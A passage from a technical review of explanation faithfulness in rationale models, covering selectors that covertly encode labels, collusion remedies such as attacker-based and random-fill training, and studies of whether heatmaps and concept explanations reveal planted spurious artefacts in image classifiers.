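In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. They add that this choice needs a justification, which may come from the explanation's purpose or from the law. American lenders, for example, must tell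 rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A highlight that merely supports the rejection would not meet this requirement, because the lender could truthfully show a minor reason and omit the main one.

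## Why do Zheng and colleagues deny that rationale models are interpretable?

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale explains a prediction only if people also understand how the selector chose it. The selector reads the whole text and is normally a neural network, as hard to understand as any other. Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask what readers expect of a highlight.

### A black box with a neat rationale

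To make the point, they describe a rationale model that anyone would reject after learning how it works:

1. Train an ordinary black-box classifier to label reviews as positive or negative from the full text.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier. It passes on the first word of the review if the answer is "positive" and the first two words if the answer is "negative".
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from the words it receives.

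For the review "Escapism in its purest form", the predictor receives either "Escapism" or "Escapism in" and can classify the review by counting the words. The model is as accurate as the classifier hidden in its selector. The rationale is faithful by the usual standard because the predictor sees nothing else, but it gives no reason for the decision, which the hidden classifier made from the full text. Requiring longer rationales would make the model look more reasonable without solving this problem, because the selector could add every relevant word and the predictor could still use only the original cue.

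Zheng and colleagues then disguise the trick. The selector still runs the hidden classifier, but now it passes on the three most positive words if the answer is "positive" and the three most negative words if it is "negative". An invented review might include the sentence "The cast is charming, funny and warm, but the plot is slow, dull and predictable." The rationale would be either "charming, funny, warm" or "slow, dull, predictable". Both look like good reasons, but neither shows why the hidden classifier chose its answer, which may have depended on something else, such as the director's name.

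Finally, one can train a single network to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together. The resulting model has the same two parts as any other rationale model, and nothing in its layout shows that the selector makes the decision. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible enough selector could learn to make the decision during ordinary training, without being designed to.

The selected words can look sensible but be about the wrong thing. Puli and colleagues imagine a review that calls the writer's day "terrible" and the movie "not great". "Terrible" is usually the stronger sign of a bad review, so a selector can use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, but then select "terrible", which describes the day.

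Later experiments produced models of both kinds. Azzolin and colleagues trained three graph networks on film reviews and rewarded their selectors for choosing only punctuation. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points at most, in one case from 84.0 to 82.6 per cent. Two of the networks almost always selected the intended punctuation, and the third did so less reliably on the test reviews. In another experiment, networks learned to give explanations that closely matched the ones people had defined as correct, while also relying on features the explanations left out. These deliberate attacks show that such models are possible, not that they are common. But the digit model learned, without any such reward, to encode its answer in the choice of a single pixel.

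### Does the selector need explaining too?

Researchers who understood the selector could find the hidden classifier inside it and reject the model. Zheng and colleagues argue that without this understanding, accepting the selector's rationale at face value is no different from accepting an ordinary black box's prediction. Most researchers already allow the predictor to be a black box, so if the selector is one too, it is unclear which part of the model is interpretable.

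Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale with the internal representation that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Similar pictures often have similar representations, so the representations have some meaning to people. Yet researchers rarely treat them as an explanation, because the network that produces them is a black box. The comparison is a little unfair to rationales, since people can read words but not a list of activations. We also know from a rationale that the predictor did not see the rest of the text. But the selector did see it, so we learn little about the model as a whole.

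Zheng and colleagues want people to understand how the input leads to the rationale as well as how the rationale leads to the output. One could object that any explanation of the selector would itself need explaining, but this practical aim suggests that explanation can stop once people understand how the selector chooses words. A selector that kept every word on a published list of sentiment words would meet their demand, since anyone could work out what it would select.

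Zheng and colleagues also think a selector should gather all the relevant evidence without bias and leave the decision to the predictor, but ordinary training can favour selectors that omit some of that evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that heart scans are informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the image, then leave the result out of its selection. The predictor can infer whether the level was abnormal from which image it receives. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for data with this branching structure, a penalty on longer selections makes it optimal to leave out features like troponin.

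Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested this on artificial data in which one feature determined which others mattered. In two of their tests, the popular methods L2X and INVASE selected that feature only 41 to 57 per cent of the time, even though the right answer always depended on it. The selected features are relevant, but the explanation leaves out the reason for selecting them, which can happen without an elaborate code.

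### Replacing one word

No standard method exists for explaining a selector, so Zheng and colleagues tested the weaker requirement that people should be able to make sense of how its choices respond to small changes in the text. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 single-sentence film reviews, each with one of five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Zheng and colleagues trained two existing designs. The "yes/no model", by Lei and colleagues, makes a yes/no choice for each word. The "graded model", by Bastings and colleagues (2019), gives each word a value from 0 to 1 and scales the word's representation by it. Zheng and colleagues counted any word with a value above zero as selected.

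To change a sentence, they hid one noun, verb or adjective and used BERT to generate 30 replacements. They kept only candidates that shared a meaning with the original word in WordNet, a dictionary database, and used the one BERT ranked highest. For example, "story" became "narrative" and "strong" became "solid".

Five graduate students each checked 20 changes. They judged that 91 of the 100 changes preserved the sentiment, and that the old rationale was still adequate in all 91 cases. Zheng and colleagues then looked only at changes that didn't alter the model's prediction.

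| | Graded model | Yes/no model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the five labels | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed it by two or more words | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Selection changes that fell on the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

The models differ most clearly in the last row. When the yes/no model changed its rationale, it usually added or dropped the word that had just been replaced. In the graded model, over 70 per cent of the changes were to other words, often five or more words away. For every 100 replacements, the graded model changed roughly 30 selections elsewhere in the sentence, compared with about 5 for the yes/no model. Most sentences had some replacements that changed the rationale, but very few had rationales that changed with nearly every replacement, so the instability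 was not confined to a few unusual sentences.

Zheng and colleagues also compared parts of speech. In the yes/no model, adverbs made up 12.9 per cent of all selected words but only 2.4 per cent of those whose selection changed. They suggest that adverbs and adjectives are stable because these words carry most of the sentiment. A simpler explanation for adverbs is that the procedure never replaced them, and most changes in this model involved the replaced word.

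In the user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw 10 examples of how a model's rationale responded to a replacement. They then had to tell the real pair of rationales from a mismatched pair in each of 20 questions. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right. Some looked for patterns in grammar or unusual wording, and one described "lots of guessing".

### What an unstable rationale shows

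The user study collected 80 answers to 20 questions, which implies four participants, too few to settle much. Guessing would produce 45 or more correct answers about one time in six, but the result is also compatible with a true success rate of about 65 per cent. Participants might have done better after 100 examples than after 10. The study does show that these selectors are not obvious, even to people with relevant training.

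The models are also a limitation. Each has about 7.3 million parameters and took about 15 minutes to train on a laptop, and both got more than half of the labels wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the graded model's higher accuracy and lower stability may reflect a trade-off between performance and interpretability. They compared only one trained model of each kind, so the difference could equally be due to the designs or to chance.

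Some of the replacements also changed the text more than the procedure intended. In a random sample, "not so much bad as bland" became "not so often bad as bland", and "there just is n't much to laugh at" became "there just be n't much to laugh at". A selector might reasonably respond to such odd grammar. Also, any value above zero counts as selection in the graded model, so a word whose value rises from 0 to 0.05 counts as newly selected even though the predictor's input has barely changed.

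A deeper problem with inferring a hidden code from instability is that many reviews contain several words that would each justify the label. A selector that picks "dull" in one version and "lifeless" in the next may be choosing between equally good reasons. The students confirmed that the old rationale was still adequate, but that does not show the new one is inadequate. The model may also have reached the same label in a slightly different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, make a similar point about a test that compares explanations across translations of the same text. A model may rely on different clues in different languages, and if it does, faithful explanations should differ too.

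*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a large language model's output, and that even the same input can produce different outputs across runs. Similar inputs are therefore weak evidence of similar reasoning.

A hidden code can also be perfectly stable. The model that selects the first word or the first two would always pass the replacement test, because it selects the same positions as long as its prediction stays the same. People could also learn to predict its rationales after a few examples without knowing why it called a review negative. So the experiment measures how hard these two selectors are to predict, which matters for Zheng and colleagues' argument, but it can't show whether a selector uses a hidden code.

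### Selecting before or after the prediction

Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that the selector in existing rationale models may determine the prediction in a hidden way, but they disagree about the remedy. Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify method first makes a prediction from the full text, then looks for words that support it. Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction, so that the predictor determines the prediction from the evidence it receives.

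They also object that in predict-select-verify, the predictor must judge sentences with some words masked. If it wasn't trained on such sentences, its answers may be arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a judgement by replacing the word with a mask. The training data contained no masks, so the prediction for the mask depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues therefore call such explanations socially misaligned, using Jacovi and Goldberg's own criterion to criticise methods like theirs.

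Jacovi and Goldberg's training on randomly highlighted texts partly answers this objection, and later results suggest that this kind of training works well. When Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random, the models became much more robust to masked text, and accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. However, the researchers could not guarantee that the random accidents no longer had any influence.

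Madsen and colleagues masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch, and found no loss of performance across 16 datasets. Models without this training did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always guesses the most common label. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The difference was consistently undetectable only in the models trained with masking.

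This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a selector does not mask words at random. Predict-select-verify searches for the shortest addition that restores a prediction, and this search may find the odd fragments on which the predictor behaves strangely. Madsen and colleagues recognised the general problem and repeated their check for each method of choosing words.

Models that select first train their predictor on the fragments it will later receive. This seems to avoid the difficulty, but it also means the predictor can learn the selector's code. Training the predictor on random masks prevents this, but may make it less reliable on deliberately chosen fragments.

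The two sides also want the rationale to support different claims. Selecting words before the prediction could support the claim that the model used only those words, whereas selecting them afterwards can support only the claim that they would have been enough for the prediction.

In support of the stronger claim, Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector leaks nothing about the label or the hidden features if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. A selector that reads the whole review before choosing will generally fail this condition.

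Zheng and colleagues' alternative, SUWR, starts with everything hidden. It reveals one feature or group of features at a time, decides from those whether to stop or reveal more, and cannot undo a choice. No part of the model sees the full input, so it cannot contain the hidden classifier they describe. SUWR correctly labelled one picture of trousers from two small patches. However, it must make its first choice before seeing any of the input, so that choice follows the same rule every time. This is tolerable for small centred pictures, but would probably be a bigger problem for reviews, where the seventh word could be anything. If a method of this kind matched the accuracy of a model that reads the full text of reviews, that would strongly support selecting first.

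One could run Madsen and colleagues' check on the highlights that predict-select-verify's search finds. One could also retrain the predictor from several random starting points and see whether the same highlights still pass. If the highlights often failed while the full-text predictions stayed the same, Zheng and colleagues' objection would still apply despite the masked training.

A different word-replacement experiment would test the claim that a rationale contains everything the model used. Researchers would look for single-word changes that do alter the prediction, then check whether the rationale includes the original word before the change or its replacement afterward. In the review of the Iranian film, those words are "Iran" and "Hawaii". If neither appears in the rationale, the selector has used information that the rationale omits. The model that selects the first word or two would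 fail this test for almost every such change later in the sentence.

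## Can selecting an explanation create a correlation that the data lack?

Liu and colleagues argue that rationale models can create spurious correlations even when the dataset has none. For example, the selector, which chooses the text that the predictor sees, can make a full stop predict a beer's rating by selecting it mainly from positive reviews.

### One hundred full stops

In an invented set of 100 reviews, 50 are positive, 50 are negative, and all contain a full stop. The selector takes each review as input and passes the full stop to the predictor in 80 per cent of the positive reviews and 20 per cent of the negative ones.

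| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing a full stop | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Reviews where the selector shows it | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Reviews where the selector hides it | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A predictor that answers "positive" whenever it sees the full stop, and "negative" otherwise, will be right 80 per cent of the time.

A reader of the rationale wants to know P(Y | Z), the probability of the label Y given the words Z. But the predictor receives only words chosen by a selector, g, so it learns P(Y | Z, g). When Z is the full stop, P(Y | Z) is 0.5 and P(Y | Z, g) is 0.8. Liu and colleagues say that earlier researchers overlooked this difference and treated the selected words as an ordinary sample of the data. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding uses much the same inequality.

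Joint training can then strengthen the imbalance. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. For a positive review, the loss is 0.22 if the selector shows the full stop (p = 0.8) and 1.61 if it hides the full stop (p = 0.2). The selector can therefore reduce the loss by showing the full stop in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones. If the shares move to 90 and 10 per cent, the predictor's confidence rises to 0.9 and the two losses become 0.11 and 2.30, so showing the full stop in a positive review reduces the loss by even more. A small accidental imbalance at the start could grow until the full stop perfectly encodes the label.

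Training also rewards the selector for choosing real praise. Whether the selector chooses praise or punctuation depends partly on which the predictor learns to use first.

### Earlier attempts to stop the collusion

Researchers had known about such codes for years and called the problem degeneration. Yu, Chang and colleagues (*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, 2019) produced it by giving the selector a full-text classifier's predicted label. The selector could then pass on this label through punctuation. With about eight words selected from each review, accuracy rose from 81.4 to 87.0 per cent, almost matching the 87.1 per cent of a classifier that read the full text. But a separate classifier reached 85.8 per cent using only the unselected words, so the selector had left out most of the evidence.

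Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training penalises the selector when this network does well. Accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6 per cent, while accuracy from the selected words stayed at 85.3 per cent. The penalty pushes the selector to include the real evidence, but it doesn't stop the selector from adding a full stop as well.

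Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, attributed the problem partly to how fast the predictor learns. It quickly picks up patterns in the poor selections of a barely trained selector, and the selector then learns to keep making those selections. In their tests, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. Their remedy is to have the selector and predictor share an encoder, the network that turns words into internal representations. They prove that if such a model fits the data perfectly, its predictor gives the same output for every selection made up only of uninformative words or punctuation, so it can't distinguish a full stop from a comma.

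To test this, they first trained the selector to signal the label by whether it selected the first word, until this signal matched the label about 75 per cent of the time. Then they trained the selector and predictor together on ratings of how the beer feels in the mouth. The ordinary model reached 87.6 per cent accuracy, but its rationales scored only 8.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the selected words match those that people marked. The shared-encoder model had an F1 of 51.0 but slightly lower accuracy, 84.8 per cent, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the model with the worse explanations.

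In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, the same group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then looked for a warning sign that doesn't require human highlights. They noticed that a predictor sometimes classifies the selected words correctly but fails on the full text. A predictor that had learned to recognise praise should classify both correctly, since the full text contains the praise too. They trained five versions of the ordinary model on hotel reviews, and the versions that did better on full texts also tended to select words that better matched the human highlights.

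They therefore check the selected words with a second predictor, which they first train on full texts and then freeze so that it can't learn the selector's code. Earlier remedies trained their extra networks alongside the selector, which could expose those networks to the same bias. But the frozen predictor has never seen fragments, so its predictions on them may be arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues warned about masked text in general.

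Other remedies change the training. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) argue that over many rounds the selector learns to exploit biases in the predictor that people can't see. They disrupt this by injecting noise into the selected words. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025) say that earlier fixes only reduce a related problem, in which either the selector or the predictor dominates and the pair settles on a poor solution, so they propose a genetic search. Joint training is still used, for example in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026).

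### What random fragments show

Liu and colleagues support their account with an experiment on beer reviews rated for aroma. They trained a selector solely to keep about a tenth of each text, with no reward for accuracy, so it chose words more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments was right about 95 per cent of the time on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58 per cent of the time on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns.

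This is weak evidence that the selector created the correlation. In the full-stop example, the code works because the selector treats positive and negative reviews differently. A selector that chooses at random shows the full stop equally often in both kinds of review, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Memorisation more likely explains much of the 95 per cent accuracy. The training set has about 30,000 reviews with an average of 144 words, so a typical fragment has about 14 words and will rarely match any other, and a network can learn each fragment's label separately. The high accuracy also did not carry over to the validation reviews. A code normally would, because the selector applies it to new reviews too. For example, the single-pixel code that Jethani and colleagues found also worked on test images. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on trivial patterns, which is hard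 to distinguish from memorisation here.

The 58 per cent probably understates how much sentiment the fragments contain, because the full-text predictor was not trained on fragments. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly selected words from beer reviews rated for appearance. It reached 65.7 per cent accuracy with a tenth of the words and 72.3 per cent with a fifth, compared with 87.6 per cent for full texts. The comparison is rough because the ratings are different, but it suggests that random words contain some evidence of sentiment, though not enough to reach 95 per cent.

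The experiment supports the first step of the account. A predictor can fit its training labels using almost any input, so early in training it may reward a selector for useless choices.

Jethani and colleagues isolated the selector's contribution better. When they gave the pixels that L2X had selected to EVAL-X, their predictor trained on random selections, accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0 to 11.4 per cent, about what guessing among ten digits would give. For recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, accuracy with L2X's selections fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent. As a remedy, their own method trains the predictor from the start on random selections, which Liu and colleagues use to demonstrate the problem. Its accuracy on the digits fell much less, from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent.

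For text, Jacovi and Goldberg's character counts had already pointed to the same effect.

### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues' second experiment tests their claim more directly. They add an attacker, a second selector that picks words from the same reviews to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor will label that review positive. If the predictor relied on praise instead, the attack would fail on any review without any.

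The attack success rate is the share of reviews for which the attacker makes the predictor give the wrong label. It was very high for the ordinary rationale model on all three beer datasets. This shows that the predictor's answer depends heavily on who selects the words, which the experiment with random fragments could not show.

A successful attack doesn't prove that the predictor uses trivial patterns, though. A review that complains about a beer's aroma may praise its colour, and an attacker can select the praise. Attackers can also find strange inputs that fool many neural networks. Counting how many of the attacker's selections contain real praise would help separate these possibilities.

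The same attacker provides the remedy. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to select words that lead the predictor to the wrong label.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to answer 50:50 when it receives the attacker's words.

In the full-stop example, the attacker would show the full stop from all 50 negative reviews. Normal training gives the predictor 40 positive and 10 negative examples of a visible full stop, and the new step adds 50 examples that count as half positive and half negative. The best answer for a full stop is then

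(40 + 25) / 100 = 0.65,

down from 0.8. The code still helps, but it helps less, so the selector has more reason to look for real evidence.

The obvious danger is that the attacker will select real praise from negative reviews and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues consider a phrase that appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones. If the selector shows it in every positive review that contains it, and the attacker does the same in the negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it means "positive" settles at

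1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this is never below 0.75, so the predictor still treats praise as positive.

But the formula applies to punctuation too. A full stop appears in every review, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and the confidence would still be 0.75 if the selector had already developed a perfect code. For praise that appears in 90 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones, it would be 0.95. The remedy therefore favours words that are more common in one class, but doesn't guarantee that the predictor will stop using the code.

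In practice, the remedy worked better than this calculation suggests. The attack success rate fell to around 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, but this is not independent evidence because the predictor was trained to answer 50:50 on the attacker's words. The match with human highlights is a better test. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human highlights to judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, but the comparison makes more sense for Liu and colleagues, who are mainly trying to explain how the text relates to the label in the data.

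The ordinary model's F1 rose in all 12 text settings they tried. These are some of the results:

| Rating and share of words selected | F1 without the remedy | F1 with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, about 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer palate, about 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| Hotel service, about 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness, about 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 |

Adding the remedy to the shared-encoder model also helped in every setting, by 0.2 to 6.9 points, so sharing an encoder seems not to have removed the whole problem.

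Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all the text experiments. Luck is unlikely to explain twelve improvements out of twelve, but it could explain the size of any one. On one of the two graph datasets, where they averaged five runs, F1 rose from 43.2 to 44.6 but varied by about 3 points between runs. The beer results also depend almost entirely on positive reviews, since only 62 of the 2,618 reviews with human highlights are negative. This is less worrying because the results also improved on the hotel reviews, which are balanced.

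The beer data may also have contained a correlation between punctuation and ratings from the start. Liu and colleagues used a version from which Lei and colleagues had removed the strong correlations between different ratings of the same beer, but happy reviewers may still use more exclamation marks.

### Filling the gaps at random

Codes like these work partly because the predictor can detect that something is missing. Most rationale models replace whatever the selector leaves out with a fixed value, usually zero. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows how this value can become a signal. In its example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate on cold days and iced drinks on warm ones. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a temperature of zero means "warm". The predictions remain accurate, but the explanation omits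 the temperature on those days.

Their method instead fills each gap with a random value from the data. In the full-stop example, every review contains a full stop, so a random replacement puts one back wherever the selector has hidden it. The predictor then receives a full stop in all 100 reviews, so the full stop gives it no information. The method actually blends the original and random values for each feature, which lets the selector and predictor train together efficiently.

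Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one feature determined which of the others mattered. They proved that when the two signs are equally likely, a model with fixed replacement values can leave out the sign-determining feature half the time without losing accuracy. Two older methods, INVASE and L2X, identified that feature in about 51 and 58 per cent of cases. *Hide&Seek* identified it in 100 per cent of cases, and in more than 99 per cent even when the features were strongly correlated.

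Ellinson and colleagues say that an ideal version of their method, with a yes/no selection and replacements that fit the selected features, makes leakage impossible. This seems too strong, because a selector can also choose a feature according to its value. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones end with an exclamation mark, and the rest with a full stop. The selector keeps exclamation marks only in positive reviews and full stops only in negative ones, and the method replaces the other endings at random. Half of the positive reviews keep their exclamation mark, and half of the others get one by chance, so 75 per cent of positive reviews now end with one, compared with 25 per cent of negative reviews. The ending now predicts the rating correctly three times out of four, although the two were unrelated in the original data. The total number of exclamation marks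 is the same as before, so the predictor's input gives no sign that anything is missing.

Jethani and colleagues' method avoids this because its predictor never learns from the selector's choices. But the predictor must handle any combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. In Ellinson and colleagues' tests, the method took 76 seconds to train and run, compared with 5 for *Hide&Seek*. It was also less accurate at identifying the important features in credit card data with artificial labels, where many features were highly correlated.

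## Can concept explanations expose a spurious correlation nobody suspected?

The researchers in the full-stop experiments knew which pattern to look for, but someone checking a model before a hospital uses it usually doesn't. A concept explanation covers only the concepts on its list, so it won't show that a model relies on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray unless someone thought to include metal tokens. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a trained model that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag on the X-ray, but who hasn't been told about the tag.

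### Planted artefacts

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained models with this fault. They used hand X-rays labelled with five stages of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

They then checked that the model depended on the artefact. They took clean pictures that the model had put in other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many the model moved to the artefact's class. They called a model faulty if it moved more than 85 per cent of these pictures, and normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent for every artefact and class.

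They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the output. They tried four such methods.
- **Concept activation** was TCAV, which scores how a small step along a concept vector changes the output. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, along with the artefacts.
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training pictures that most influenced the model's error on a given picture.

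Three measures compare explanations from faulty and normal models.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A faulty model's explanation of a picture with the artefact, and an ideal explanation that marks only the artefact | The method finds the artefact when the user picks the right picture |
| Cause for concern | A faulty and a normal model's explanations of clean pictures | Clean pictures give the user no warning |
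| False alarm | A faulty and a normal model's explanations of pictures with the artefact | The user may suspect a normal model |

For heatmaps, the values are visual similarities, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across the four methods and three datasets:

| Artefact | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
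|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.47–0.88 | 0.32–0.75 | 0.45–0.73 |
| Blur | 0.13–0.35 | 0.22–0.71 | 0.33–0.73 |

The heatmaps usually marked the tag when it was in the image, but they did badly with the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. They also tended to mark the tag for normal models, which ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of clean pictures don't reveal the fault, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. For the tag, three of the four methods had cause-for-concern values between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity on their scale, so the faulty and normal models' heatmaps did look different. But two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and none of the measures tests this. The engineer also has only one model, and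 a slightly unusual heatmap of a clean X-ray wouldn't give her a reason to look for a tag.

TCAV's result depended on whether the list of concepts included the artefact. When it did, a statistical test could distinguish the faulty model's scores from the normal model's for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. When the list contained only ordinary concepts, the test found no difference for any artefact. Six concepts are few for such a test, so it could have missed small differences. Still, an engineer who tested only the wrist and the finger joints would have seen nothing wrong. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms about normal models than heatmaps did.

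Training-point ranking also worked only if the user chose the right picture to explain. For an X-ray with a tag, the faulty model's most influential training pictures included more tagged ones. However, a common check of these rankings is whether the top training pictures belong to the same class as the picture being explained. Faulty models did better on this check than normal ones, so a user who relied on it would have gained confidence in the wrong model.

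### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
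|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible spurious signals rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for users who haven't been warned. This is a little harsh, since users of heatmaps and TCAV who weren't warned still rated the faulty model a point below the normal one. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided, and vague doubt is much less useful than knowing the model depends on a tag.

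### A signal that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations may contain more information than these measures detect. They replace the user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on models not used to train it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

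The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of model are equally common and the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if faulty and normal models produce explanations with the same distribution, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

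One advantage of the divergence score is that it has a clear baseline. Cardozo and colleagues made artificial heatmaps, some of pure noise and some ideal ones that marked the artefact exactly. The divergence score was 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps, while the cause-for-concern measure was 0.996 for noise and 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps. The divergence score also allows direct comparisons between heatmaps, training pictures and concepts, whereas Adebayo and colleagues needed a different test for each.

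For the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes and three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each artefact they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models, and used 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 to test it.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
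| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Every method beat guessing. Heatmaps of the 3D shapes identified faulty models at least 98 per cent of the time, even on clean pictures from classes that never had the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use. Concept explanations did worst overall, partly because a few concept values carry less information than a whole heatmap. They worked mainly on pictures that contained the artefact.

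The two studies define detection differently. Adebayo and colleagues require a user to notice that something is wrong, while Cardozo and colleagues require only that a trained classifier can tell the explanations apart. A classifier can easily pick up differences that would not alert a user to a problem.

The second standard is also easier to meet than the phrase "unknown spurious correlations" in Cardozo and colleagues' title suggests. Nobody told their classifier where the artefact was, but it learned from 70 models that had the same artefact, each labelled as faulty. The engineer with the knee X-rays has no such collection, and she could make one only if she already suspected the tag. A classifier could help her only if it recognised models that depend on artefacts absent from its training.

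### When the right concept is on the list

Concept explanations do much better when the list includes the culprit. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a picture that the model got wrong and ask which concepts would have to change for the model to get it right. They use 168 concept vectors, from "snow" to "blurriness", and choose a weight for each to minimise

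error after adding w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … to the activations + penalty on the weights,

where c₁ is the first concept vector and w₁ its weight. The penalty keeps the number of concepts small. The method also can't add snow to a picture that already has it. If a large positive weight for "snow" would turn a misclassified dog into a dog, the model probably expects dogs to come with snow.

Abid and colleagues tested this by training 20 models to recognise five animals. For each model, one animal always appeared in the training pictures with the same object or setting, such as dogs with snow. They then explained 50 of each model's mistakes on pictures without the planted concept, and counted how often that concept ranked among the top three in the explanation. It did so 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2 per cent for concepts chosen at random. The rate was at least 94 per cent for 16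 of the 20 models, and the lowest was 70 per cent, for dogs on grass. The method still found the concept in most cases when only about a fifth of the training pictures contained it.

A concept can also rank in the top three when the training data didn't have the planted correlation. Abid and colleagues explained a control model trained on ordinary mixtures of pictures. "Water" was among the top three concepts for 66 per cent of its bird mistakes, and "horse" for half of its dog mistakes in one comparison. The control model may have had a milder version of the same bias, since its network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, but a user could not tell this from the ranking.

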